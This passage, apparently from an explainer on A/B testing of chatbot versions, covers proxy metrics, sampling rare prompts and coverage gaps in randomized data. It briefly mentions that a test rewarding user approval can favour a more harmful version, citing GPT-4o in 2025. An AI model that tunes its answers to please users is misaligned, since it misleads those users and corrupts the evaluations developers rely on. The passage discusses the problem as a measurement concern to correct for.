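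A test can also favour the more harmful version if the outcome it measures is a poor guide to quality, as happened with GPT-4o in 2025. Having experts rate a random sample of the displayed answers would give the developer a second measure that doesn't depend on pleasing the user.

A random slice is impractical for studying rare prompts. If a type of question makes up one prompt in a thousand and users rate 1% of answers, collecting 1,470 ratings on it per group requires showing users 147 million answers per group. The developer can instead randomise a larger share of those prompts and weight them back down when calculating an overall average, or pay people to judge them all.

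Randomly choosing which existing version answers cannot show how people would react to behavior that none of those versions produces. For example, if no version ever expresses uncertainty, the randomized data will contain no answers that do, however much is collected. The developer has to create such answers, by instructing a model or having people write them, and include them in the random selection. This fills only the gaps the developer has thought of, and a later policy may still produce other kinds of answers during training that the data doesn't cover.
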